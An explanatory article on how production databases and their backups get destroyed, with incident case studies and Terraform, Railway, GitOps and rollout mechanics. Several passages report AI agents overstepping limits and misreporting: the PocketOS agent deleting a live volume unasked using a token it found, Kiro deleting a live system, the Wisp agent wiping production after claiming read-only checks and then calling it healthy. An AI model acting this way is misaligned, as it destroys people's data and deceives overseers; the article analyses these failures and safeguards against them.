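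Such a copy may lack passwords or other columns that the analysts never needed, and restoring all of it would bring back customers who had asked the shop to delete them. If the warehouse records the time of each deletion, engineers can restore only the customers deleted at 15:00.

### Travis CI, March 2018

Travis CI automatically tests code when developers upload a change. At 12:04 UTC on 13 March 2018, someone accidentally ran a query that truncated all tables in its production database, according to Konstantin Haase's account for the company, quoted in SRE Weekly. In Voice of the DBA's *The Right Connection* (2018), Steve Jones writes that staff had connected to the wrong database. He admits he once emptied a production lookup table with a `DELETE` that had no condition, and rebuilt it within minutes from a copy elsewhere.

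GitHub had made much the same mistake in 2010. Its test suite destroyed and re-created the database before every run to start clean, and a configuration error pointed the suite at the production database. GitHub's *Today's Outage* says the company immediately began restoring from its most recent backup. An ordinary physical replica could not have helped either company.

After Travis CI's restore there was an account mix-up, and the company issued a security advisory as well as a postmortem. A restore can mix up accounts when the application has kept running on empty tables. Suppose the shop's table is truncated at 15:00 and the numbering of new rows restarts at 1, which MySQL does by default and Postgres does on request. At 15:02 a customer called Maria signs in. The application finds no account for her, creates one with the number 1, and gives her browser a cookie that identifies her as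 customer 1. At 17:20 the engineers load the backup, in which customer 1 is Otto. Maria's cookie is still valid and now opens Otto's account.

The same clash can happen without a restart. The backup also restores the counter for new customer numbers to where it stood at 02:00, so the shop reissues numbers it has assigned since then. A person or system that still holds one of those numbers then reaches the wrong record. GitHub had a version of this problem in 2012, when an outdated database server temporarily took over. Redis, a separate data store, identified records by numbers that the main database had generated, and the two stores no longer matched. GitHub (2012) reported that some events appeared on the wrong users' dashboards.

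The shop can prevent this by closing the site as soon as it discovers the loss. Before reopening, it should end every session that began after the error, clear its caches and move the counter past every number already used.

### Agents and live replicas

In 2026 an agent wiped the production database of Wisp, which makes blogging software. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces the wipe to the Prisma mistake that Antipov describes, in which the live database's address is given as the scratch database's. The agent was working in a leftover folder that contained production credentials with owner-level rights. Before the wipe it announced "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes", and afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy. The command ran at 14:32:39 UTC, and the first returning user received a new account 72 seconds later, which left very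 little time to notice the loss and close the site.

Wisp's engineers first had to find out whether the agent had deleted rows or dropped tables, because both leave a table that looks empty. Postgres's statistics showed almost no deleted rows and listed the tables as newly created. Prisma's own history table was gone, while tables that Prisma did not manage had survived. This pointed to a drop, so no rows marked as deleted were left to recover.

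Neither Wisp nor the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, which dates the case Antipov describes to 28 July 2026, mentions replicas. The best evidence of an agent's change damaging a live replica comes from an experiment by PostgresAI, which let AI models change Postgres clusters, each with a primary and a replica, while other programs were using them. Acting alone, the models caused 13 measured harms. One model, Grok 4.7, dropped indexes that looked unused. An index lets the database find rows without reading the whole table, and Postgres counts its use separately on each server. Nothing on the primary needed these indexes, but an important query on the replica did. A physical replica cannot keep an index that the primary lacks, so the drop crippled the replica.

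Losing the index did much less damage than losing a table would have, because an engineer can rebuild an index from the table. Skill did not reliably prevent harm. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five repeats of one task it broke an unstated rule against restarting the database.

PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through a system in which one model proposes a change, a fixed program rehearses it on a cloned cluster, and a second model reviews the results. The system blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. These results are promising, but PostgresAI designed the system and tested it on changes it had already studied. The rehearsal has to include a replica running its usual queries, because checks on the primary alone missed the dropped indexes.

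## How can one infrastructure command delete a system together with its backups?

A `DELETE` or `DROP TABLE` statement removes data inside a database but leaves the server, its disk and its backups in place. An agent can also delete the whole database server through the control plane, the interface that customers of cloud providers such as AWS use to create, change and delete servers, databases, disks and networks. Customers usually manage their backups there too, often with the same credentials, so a single request can delete a database and its backups.

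Many teams leave these requests to an infrastructure-as-code tool. They write text files describing the servers, networks and databases they want, and the tool creates, changes or deletes real resources to match. HashiCorp's Terraform is one of the best-known tools of this kind.

### Terraform and its state file

Suppose the shop's configuration, the files that describe its website, lists five resources: a network, a database, a web server, a load balancer that sends visitors to the server, and a DNS record that points the shop's web address to the load balancer.

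The configuration calls the database `aws_db_instance.shop`, but AWS uses a different identifier, such as `db-live-1`. Terraform links the two in a state file, where it records the identifier of each resource it creates. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes used tags (labels on the resources themselves) instead, but not every resource or provider supports them. According to HashiCorp's *State*, the state file is by default a local file called `terraform.tfstate`. HashiCorp recommends shared remote storage instead, partly because a local file is easy to lose.

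Users mostly work with these commands:

1. `terraform plan` looks up each resource in the state file at the provider, compares the result with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. It changes nothing itself. It also doesn't search the account for resources that are missing from the state file.
2. `terraform apply` makes the same kind of plan, shows it and waits for someone to type "yes". It then sends the requests to the control plane and updates the state file. With the option `-auto-approve`, it doesn't wait.
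3. `terraform destroy` plans the deletion of every resource in the state file, waits for "yes" and deletes them all. It accepts `-auto-approve` too.

`terraform apply` can also delete a database. If someone removes the database from the configuration and runs the command, Terraform deletes the real database because it is still listed in the state file, as HashiCorp confirms. KDE's mirrors similarly deleted repositories that were missing from a list. An agent can also cause Terraform to delete a database by renaming it in the configuration files. Unless the agent records the change as a rename, Terraform deletes the existing database and creates an empty one under the new name. Some teams run controllers that apply every change to the files automatically.

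Suppose an engineer at the shop moves to a new laptop and copies the configuration but not the state file. An agent on the new laptop runs `terraform apply`. Terraform has no record of the existing resources, so it tries to create all five again. Some requests may fail because a name is already in use. If they all succeed, the account holds five live resources and five duplicates, and the new laptop's state file lists only the duplicates.

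The agent can delete the duplicates with `terraform destroy` without affecting the live shop. But if someone first copies the old laptop's state file over the new one, the same command in the same folder deletes the live shop and leaves the duplicates running, because the state file now lists the shop instead.

| State file in the folder | What `terraform apply` does | What `terraform destroy` does |
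|---|---|---|
| Missing or empty | Creates five duplicates | Deletes nothing |
| Lists the five duplicates | Changes nothing | Deletes the duplicates |
| Lists the five live resources | Changes nothing | Deletes the live shop |

Terraform prints the same summary, "0 to add, 0 to change, 5 to destroy", whether it is about to delete five valuable resources or five worthless duplicates. Only the details above the summary, such as the identifiers, show which five will be deleted. The prompt that follows warns that "There is no undo" in both cases.

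Terraform also avoids an obstacle that might slow down a person. Google's cloud refuses to delete a network that still contains a server, so someone deleting the network by hand would get an error message and perhaps reconsider. Terraform works out the right order and deletes the server first. In the example in HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, deleting the server took 16 seconds and deleting its network took another 37. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that users typically won't want to destroy long-lived objects in production, and recommends the command for temporary development systems.

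`terraform destroy` leaves the configuration intact, so the shop can run `terraform apply` and get a new network, server and load balancer fairly quickly. The configuration describes the database but not its contents, so the new database will be empty and the shop will need a backup to restore its customer records.

### Why the backups disappear too

A cloud provider may delete a backup along with the resource it came from. AWS does this by default with the automated backups in RDS, its managed database service. RDS makes these backups daily and keeps them for a period the owner sets. The owner can also take manual snapshots at any time and request a final snapshot just before deletion. The table lists the deletion rules from AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* and its API reference, *DeleteDBInstance*.

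| Copy | What happens when a program deletes the database |
|---|---|
| Automated backups in the same region | AWS deletes them immediately, unless the request asks to keep them until their retention period ends |
| Automated backups copied to another region | They stay |
| Final snapshot | AWS takes one, unless the request says to skip it |
| Manual snapshots | They stay |
| Read replicas in the same region | Each becomes an independent database |

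When a program asks AWS to delete an RDS database without mentioning its automated backups, AWS deletes them too, although an AWS help article says without qualification that RDS keeps them. Terraform's AWS add-on has the same default, according to a copy of its documentation that OpenFabr publishes. A likely reason is cost, because AWS charges for the backups it retains and someone who deletes a test database rarely wants to keep paying for them.

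The final snapshot is a better default. According to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*, it doesn't expire, unlike a retained automated backup. But a deletion request has to either name the snapshot or skip it. Skipping is convenient for test databases, which developers create and delete often, but a test configuration may later run a live shop. If the configuration skips the final snapshot and leaves the other settings at their defaults, one `terraform destroy` deletes the database and all of its automated backups in that region.

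Deleting only the primary server leaves its replicas intact, unlike a wrong SQL statement, which spreads to them. But if the shop created its replicas with the same Terraform configuration, the state file lists them too, and `terraform destroy` removes them along with the primary. The same applies to a manual snapshot created through Terraform.

AWS tells customers who delete a database by mistake to contact its support team immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. According to its reference for the deletion request, however, the automated backups can't be recovered. At least one customer has got its data back by contacting support.

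### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and machine learning, and he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. The club's course platform on AWS held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the platform on 26 February 2026.

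He wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code advised him to give the site a Terraform setup of its own. He added it to the course platform's setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the incident, he says that the development and live versions of the platform also shared a single state file. The deletion then came about as follows:

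1. At about 10 pm, Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` on Grigorev's new computer. He expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. The state file was still on his old computer, although he had assumed it was in remote storage.
2. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so it was already creating the resources while he tried to make sense of the plan. He stopped it partway.
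3. He told Claude Code to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he says he explicitly told it not to touch production.
4. Meanwhile he packed up the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the state file, and moved the archive to the new one. He thought the clean-up was finished, and pointed Claude Code to the archive so that it could compare the resources.
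5. Claude Code unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. Claude Code was still deleting duplicates and ran into difficulties. It proposed `terraform destroy`, which it said "would be cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it.
7. At about 11 pm, the command deleted the live database, the network, the load balancers and the servers that ran the platform.

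The agent's reasoning was correct for the state file it started with, which listed the duplicates. After the swap, the file listed the course platform instead, so by Terraform's rules the command would have left any remaining duplicates alone. The instruction to spare production had no effect on Terraform because it existed only in Grigorev's conversation with the agent.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because RDS made a backup every night at 2 am. The RDS event log listed that morning's backup, but when he clicked on it, nothing opened. AWS support later told him that the request was clearly to delete everything, so it had presumably skipped the final snapshot too.

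Grigorev couldn't open a technical support ticket on his existing plan. Around midnight he upgraded, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support replied within 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that he couldn't see, and made it available in his account about 24 hours after the deletion. He restored the database from it late on 27 February, including a table of course answers with 1,943,200 rows. If the snapshot was the 2 am backup, it was taken about 21 hours before the deletion, but Grigorev doesn't mention any missing homework.

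"This incident was my fault," he writes. He blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them, for relying on backups whose recovery he had never fully tested, and for making the database too easy to delete. He told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude and that the real problem was a process that let it reach production.

Grigorev blames the agent less than he could. Claude Code had unpacked the archive itself, and checking the deletion plan would have revealed the course database. Grigorev says he would never have unpacked his live state file into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy` himself. But he had turned off the permission requests that would have made him stop and read each plan. He now reviews every plan, runs the commands himself and keeps the state file in remote storage.

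### PocketOS, April 2026

An agent can delete a system together with its backups without using Terraform. PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, kept its database on a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud provider Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives his account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026.

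The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

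The agent then sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume that held the live database. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume within nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

The same deletion would have been reversible for 48 hours on Railway's website, but a request through the API took effect immediately. Railway's API documentation had warned that the request permanently deletes the volume and all its data. A Railway employee quotes that warning in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April.

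The backups disappeared with the volume. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers could schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups and keep the monthly ones for 89 days. But Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that Railway stored them in the volume itself. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" on the website. The two accounts differ on whether the backup data was gone, but in both, one request left the customer without access to the database or its backups.

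Published accounts also differ on what PocketOS finally recovered, mainly because Crane wrote his before the recovery. On the Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he reported that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. People were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

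On the Sunday, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" once he found out. Cooper confirmed the recovery to ABC News, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data".

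The three-month gap was therefore temporary. Only Railway states outright that the recovery was complete, but Crane also said that his data came back. The 30 minutes don't include the wait before Cooper got involved. Crane had noticed the deletion and publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes, so recovery took roughly two days including that wait.

Railway restored the data from what it calls disaster backups. It keeps these at another site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. They are not a general remedy for wrong commands. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside the database asked Railway to restore it the same way. The reply said that this and deleting a volume were "two very different scenarios", because Railway keeps such a snapshot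 for deletions of the volume itself.

### The dispute over who was at fault

Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, and the agent's own rules forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but neither prevented the deletion. Crane considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data there. He put off the question of the model's responsibility, but said he had been using what he considered the best model on sale, so the deletion couldn't be blamed on using a cheap one.

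In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, but concedes that the agent used an old part of the API that lacked Railway's delayed deletion. Abdelwahab is more self-critical, writing that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project but didn't make it obvious which kind to choose when creating a token.

This corrects Crane's claim that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. But the tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of an account they cover, and he doesn't mention one that could change domains but not delete volumes. Even if Crane had chosen the narrowest kind, a token for the live site's domains might have been able to delete the live volume.

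Railway's users were also divided. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user replied that people who don't leave the key to their live system in a random file should be fine. Another called the reach of the tokens dangerous. The backup specialists who host the podcast episode *Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault* hold the model responsible for breaking its rules, but they give more weight to poor backup design and to credentials that allowed far more than the task required. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

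Many reports quoted the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents may try to please the user. The confession is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the request it sent is a much more reliable record of what it did.

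The model made the original mistake by deleting a volume without being asked and without checking which one it was. PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. But Railway's design let a single mistaken request take effect immediately and delete the backups too. Railway now delays deletions made through the API, including deletions of backups.

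### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its systems though no one sent a deletion command. It ran them in Google Cloud VMware Engine, which gives each customer a private cloud, meaning a group of servers reserved for that customer's virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) reports the findings of an internal review.

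In early 2023, Google's operators set up one of UniSuper's private clouds with an internal tool and left one parameter blank. The tool defaulted to a fixed one-year term, which nobody knew it would do. When the term ended, Google's system automatically deleted the private cloud. Google warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no warning.

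Staff from UniSuper and Google Cloud worked around the clock to recover the private cloud, which included hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reports that UniSuper planned to begin restoring services to members on 9 May, at first with balances from 29 April. All services were back by 15 May, according to IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024).

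The two companies first described a wider loss than Google later reported. In a joint statement of 8 May, published by UniSuper (2024), they said the fund had duplicated its systems in "two geographies" and that the deletion had hit both. In its review, published on 24 May, Google said the incident affected one private cloud, which was spread across two zones in one region. A region is a geographical area, and a zone is a separate part of the provider's facilities within it.

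Google's later version is probably right, and the joint statement probably used "two geographies" loosely to mean the two zones. Google had an obvious interest in making the incident look small, but its review is more specific than the joint statement, and UniSuper has added a note to its page saying that Google's information clarifies the statement. In both versions, the duplicate was useless because it belonged to the same private cloud that Google's system deleted.

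UniSuper's backups in Google Cloud Storage, a separate service in the same region, survived. Google says that these and third-party backup software were "instrumental" in the recovery. The earlier joint statement mentioned only backups with another provider, which it said had "minimised data loss". Neither document specifies how much data came from each source or whether any was still missing after the recovery.

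Deleting the private cloud left the fund's backups in Google's own storage service intact, according to Google's review, even though they were probably closer to the lost systems than another provider's backups would have been. A popular version of the story credits only the outside provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) says that the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google without a third-party backup, which the review contradicts. A commentator in IT Brew concludes that organisations should keep backups with more than one cloud provider.

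The advice to use a second provider is still sensible. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both depended on copies that their providers happened to keep, which is less reassuring when the provider's own system causes the deletion. A provider can also cut off a customer without deleting anything. Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, and took Railway offline, which led The Pragmatic Engineer to republish its article. During such a block, the customer may be unable to reach backups in the same account even if they are undamaged.

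## How do deployment pipelines multiply one bad change?

An agent can damage live systems even if it has no credentials for them. If it can get a change into the shop's code repository, the deployment pipeline tests the change and installs it on the live systems using the pipeline's own credentials.

AI agents now trigger many deployments. *The Rollback Is the Product*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that the web hosting company Vercel said in June 2026 that it handled about six million deployments a day. Agents triggered more than half of them, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many were previews, so agents' share of changes to live sites may be lower.

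### One commit on its way to a thousand servers

Suppose the shop has grown to a thousand web servers, which all run the same program and use the same customer database. The shop has closed its loyalty scheme, and a developer asks an agent to remove the code for it. The agent deletes the code and its tests, and adds a migration (a short script that changes the database's structure) to drop the `loyalty_points` column from the customer table. But the shop still owes customers for their unspent points, and that column is the only record of them.

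1. The agent pushes its commit to a branch and asks to merge it into the main version of the code.
2. The pipeline creates a test database, runs all the migrations on it and then runs the shop's tests. They pass.
3. The pipeline builds the program into a package with a version number.
4. A reviewer approves the change and merges it.
5. The pipeline runs the migration once on the live database. The column disappears from the primary, and the replicas usually drop it within a second.
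6. The pipeline installs the package on the thousand servers and restarts the program on each.

Until step 5, the shop can stop the change without losing anything. After that, it needs a backup. The table shows why none of the usual checks would stop this commit.

| Check | What it can catch | Why the dropped column passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Faults in behaviour that someone wrote a test for | No test covers the debt to customers, and the agent deleted the loyalty tests |
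| Build | Code that doesn't compile | The migration is valid code |
| Approval | Anything the reviewer notices and understands | The task was to remove the loyalty scheme, and the column belongs to it |
| Health checks after installation | Crashes, errors and slow responses | The new program never reads the column, so nothing fails |

The test database holds only invented customers, so dropping a column there destroys nothing anyone would miss. A deletion in an infrastructure file passes just as easily, because removing the live database from the file is the same kind of edit as removing a forgotten test server. The shop could have the pipeline hold any migration that drops or deletes something until a second person approves it. This would also delay harmless clean-ups, but those are probably too rare for the delay to matter.

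A careful reviewer can catch errors that tests miss. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of the code review firm CodeRabbit describes code from an AI assistant that looked perfectly valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the firm's live database.

Some changes are merged without any review, and their number rose by 31.3% in Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, cited by paddo. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and 81% had seen a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging software, and the leaders judged for themselves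 whether AI was involved, so it is better evidence of how common such incidents seem to managers than of how often AI causes them.

### How many servers does a staged rollout save?

If a pipeline installs a faulty package on a thousand servers at once, the fault reaches all of them before anyone can react. In a staged rollout, the pipeline installs the package on a small share of the servers first and halts if they fail.

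Suppose the shop deploys a change to 1, then 10, then 100 per cent of its 1,000 servers, and waits equally long after each of the first two stages. For simplicity, assume installation takes no time and the pipeline halts as soon as the fault shows. The table gives the number of servers affected by then.

| Wait at each stage | Time to reach all servers | Fault shows after 5 minutes | Fault shows after 5 hours |
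|---|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 hours | 6 hours | 10 | 100 |
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 10 | 10 |

A crash at startup shows within minutes, so even a ten-minute wait limits it to ten servers. A slow memory leak might take five hours to show, and with a one-hour wait it would by then have been on every server for three hours. Slow alerts also reduce the protection a wait gives. If a fault shows after 5 minutes but the alert comes 20 minutes later, a change released with ten-minute waits will already be on every server.

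In December 2024, OpenAI had an outage after its deployment pipeline applied a faulty change to all of its clusters (groups of servers). The engineer's blog ahmet.im quotes the timeline from OpenAI's postmortem. The pipeline started at 2:23 pm and applied the change between 2:51 and 3:20. The first alerts came at 3:13, 22 minutes into the 29-minute rollout. The fault had not appeared when OpenAI tested the change on a staging cluster, which was probably much smaller.

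Large companies often wait longer before releasing a change everywhere. According to paddo, Amazon starts with one machine and then a small region, waits hours between steps and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, so a fault that takes five hours to show would reach 5% of users. Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year, and its pipeline automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases because they failed checks. Stripe hasn't said how many of those failures were false alarms.

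But these percentages count servers or users, and the shop's thousand servers share one database. The migration runs before the first stage, so the column is gone for every customer while 99% of the servers still run the old program. A faulty clean-up job on the first ten servers can also delete any customer's records. Stages protect data only if each stage has its own database, such as one per region.

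### Configuration often skips the stages

A program also reads settings and data while it runs, such as usage limits, access rules or lists of blocked addresses. Companies can change these without installing a new version, and they often send the changes everywhere at once so that they take effect quickly, for example to block an attack.

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites from data centres in hundreds of cities. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) says that, until recently, the company released new software gradually, while a configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds. New software went first to its own employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If something looked wrong at any stage, the system could reverse the software release automatically.

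paddo reviews recent outages at Cloudflare, AWS, Microsoft and GitHub and concludes that configuration, data or automation triggered them, although the major ones also needed a bug already present in the code. At AWS in October 2025, two copies of the same automation ran at once. One applied an outdated plan for an internet address record, and the other's clean-up then deleted that record while it was live. The database service DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours.

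### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's Service Control checks requests to Google Cloud against each customer's policies and quotas. Each region runs its own copy, which reads from a local database, but Google replicates the policy data between regions almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report, whose timeline starts two weeks before the outage.

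On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. Nothing failed during the rollout, because the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change and none occurred. The code could not handle a blank field. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. Google says that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging. Longer waits between regions would have helped only if such a policy change had occurred during the rollout.

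The policy change, which contained unintended blank fields, came at about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed in each region, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

Google's engineers responded within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, which Google calls a red button. It was ready to roll out about 25 minutes into the incident and fully rolled out within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many restarting programs queried the database at once that they overloaded it, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage had also disabled Google's public status service, so customers got the first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

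Google could hardly have responded much faster, but the bad data reached every region within seconds. Only a check before or during replication could have limited the damage to a few regions.

Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default, and to let requests through when a check itself fails. It also promised to roll out global data in stages, with enough time to detect problems, even where the business wants the data everywhere almost instantly.

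On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they reversed the change. Google Cloud (2026) then promised "mandatory validation checkpoints" in its rollouts.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. A feature file lists the traits the model should consider. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to all its machines so that the model could keep up with new bots.

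Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which made a second set of tables visible to the query. The query did not specify which set to use, so it returned duplicate traits. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
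|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare deploys the permissions change |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the damage by routing two services around the faulty software |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from making and sending new files |
| 14:30 | An earlier file is in place worldwide, and most traffic flows again |
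| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Detection took three minutes, but finding the trigger took two more hours. One reason was that the permissions change was going out gradually. The file was bad only when the query ran on an updated part of the database, so every five minutes the whole network might fail or recover. The engineers suspected an attack, and more strongly because Cloudflare's status page, which another provider hosts, had also gone down by coincidence. Rolling out the database change gradually made the fault harder to diagnose and did not limit the damage, because the resulting file still went to the whole network.

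Replacing the file took only six minutes once the engineers had stopped the supply of new files. They had an earlier version, and nothing else needed restoring.

Cloudflare promised to check files it generates itself as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches for turning features off worldwide. On 5 December, another configuration change that spread within seconds broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company then put other work aside to extend staged rollouts to configuration, and reported finishing this work in May 2026. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if server health worsens. Software that cannot read a new file now keeps using the old one. According to Cloudflare, the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

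That is Cloudflare's own assessment, but the design directly addresses what went wrong. A staged rollout doesn't always prevent an outage, however. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a similar service, had both a staged rollout and a known good configuration to return to, but it still failed for eight and a half hours on 29 October 2025. paddo attributes the outage to a missing test, because the settings caused trouble only when two versions of the control system had processed them.

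### Controllers that delete whatever leaves the repository

Many companies run their programs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes them across a cluster of machines. In a setup called GitOps, a Git repository describes everything that should run on the cluster. A controller regularly compares the cluster with this description and changes the cluster to match. An agent that can merge a change into the repository can therefore change what runs on the cluster without any access to the cluster itself.

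Argo CD and Flux are two common controllers. According to its *Automated Sync Policy*, Argo CD looks for differences at least every three minutes by default. It creates and updates resources automatically, but deletes those that have disappeared from the repository only if the owner turns on automatic pruning. Even then, it won't prune if the repository lists nothing at all, unless the owner turns off that protection too.

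Flux's *Kustomization* lists pruning as a required setting, so owners must choose whether to turn it on, and the documentation's main examples do. The page is named after the object that tells Flux which folder of the repository to apply. Flux records what it has applied, much as Terraform does in its state file, and with pruning on, it deletes anything on that record that is missing from the latest version of the folder. If someone deletes the Kustomization object itself while pruning is on, Flux by default deletes everything it has applied from that folder. Owners can exempt individual resources with a label, which would be wise for anything that holds data.

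Pruning is useful because unneeded services would otherwise keep running, cost money and perhaps contain unpatched security holes. But a controller cannot distinguish a deliberate removal from an accidental one. The empty-repository check would have helped KDE's mirrors if the bad project list had been empty, but a list with even one entry left would still pass.

iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells such a case at the travel company Skyscanner. On 24 August 2021, an edit that was supposed to have no effect removed the curly brackets around a variable in a template. The file went to all regions immediately. The resulting description contained no valid services, so Argo CD deleted 478 of them worldwide. The website and apps were down for four and a half hours, and full recovery took two more days.

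A controller can also destroy a service by replacing it. InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes a merged change that accidentally gave two objects the same name. Argo CD applied the objects in file order, so the later one replaced the earlier one, which was the core of the company's cloud database service. The replacement immediately deleted an entire production environment.

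One Monday morning at Blended Labs, an AI coding agent working with a developer on repository changes removed the root Flux configuration, and the live system went down. According to Blended Labs' *How I took down prod*, recovery took 11 minutes and three commands, because the repository still had the earlier version and Flux rebuilt the cluster from it. *How I took down prod* recommends GitOps as well as better guardrails, which is fair, since the same automation spread both the deletion and the repair.

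Engineers have to make such repairs through the repository. Argo CD doesn't allow a rollback while automatic syncing is on. If its self-healing option is also on, it reverses direct changes to the cluster, by default after five seconds. If an engineer re-creates a pruned service by hand, the controller may therefore delete it again.

### Kiro and the missing approval

Agents with enough permissions can change live systems without going through the pipeline's checks. The Financial Times reported that this happened at AWS in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes on its own. It chose to delete and re-create the system, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage and said that Amazon's AI tools had the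 permissions of a human operator without mandatory review by a colleague.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. Amazon also argued, as quoted by GeekWire, that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action.

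The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro made the change, nor did it describe the change. Excessive permissions explain why the agent could delete the system, but not why it chose to. A colleague shown a plan to delete and re-create a live service would probably have asked questions, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The case is good evidence that Amazon had let an agent work without the approval step, though it reveals little about how well Kiro works.

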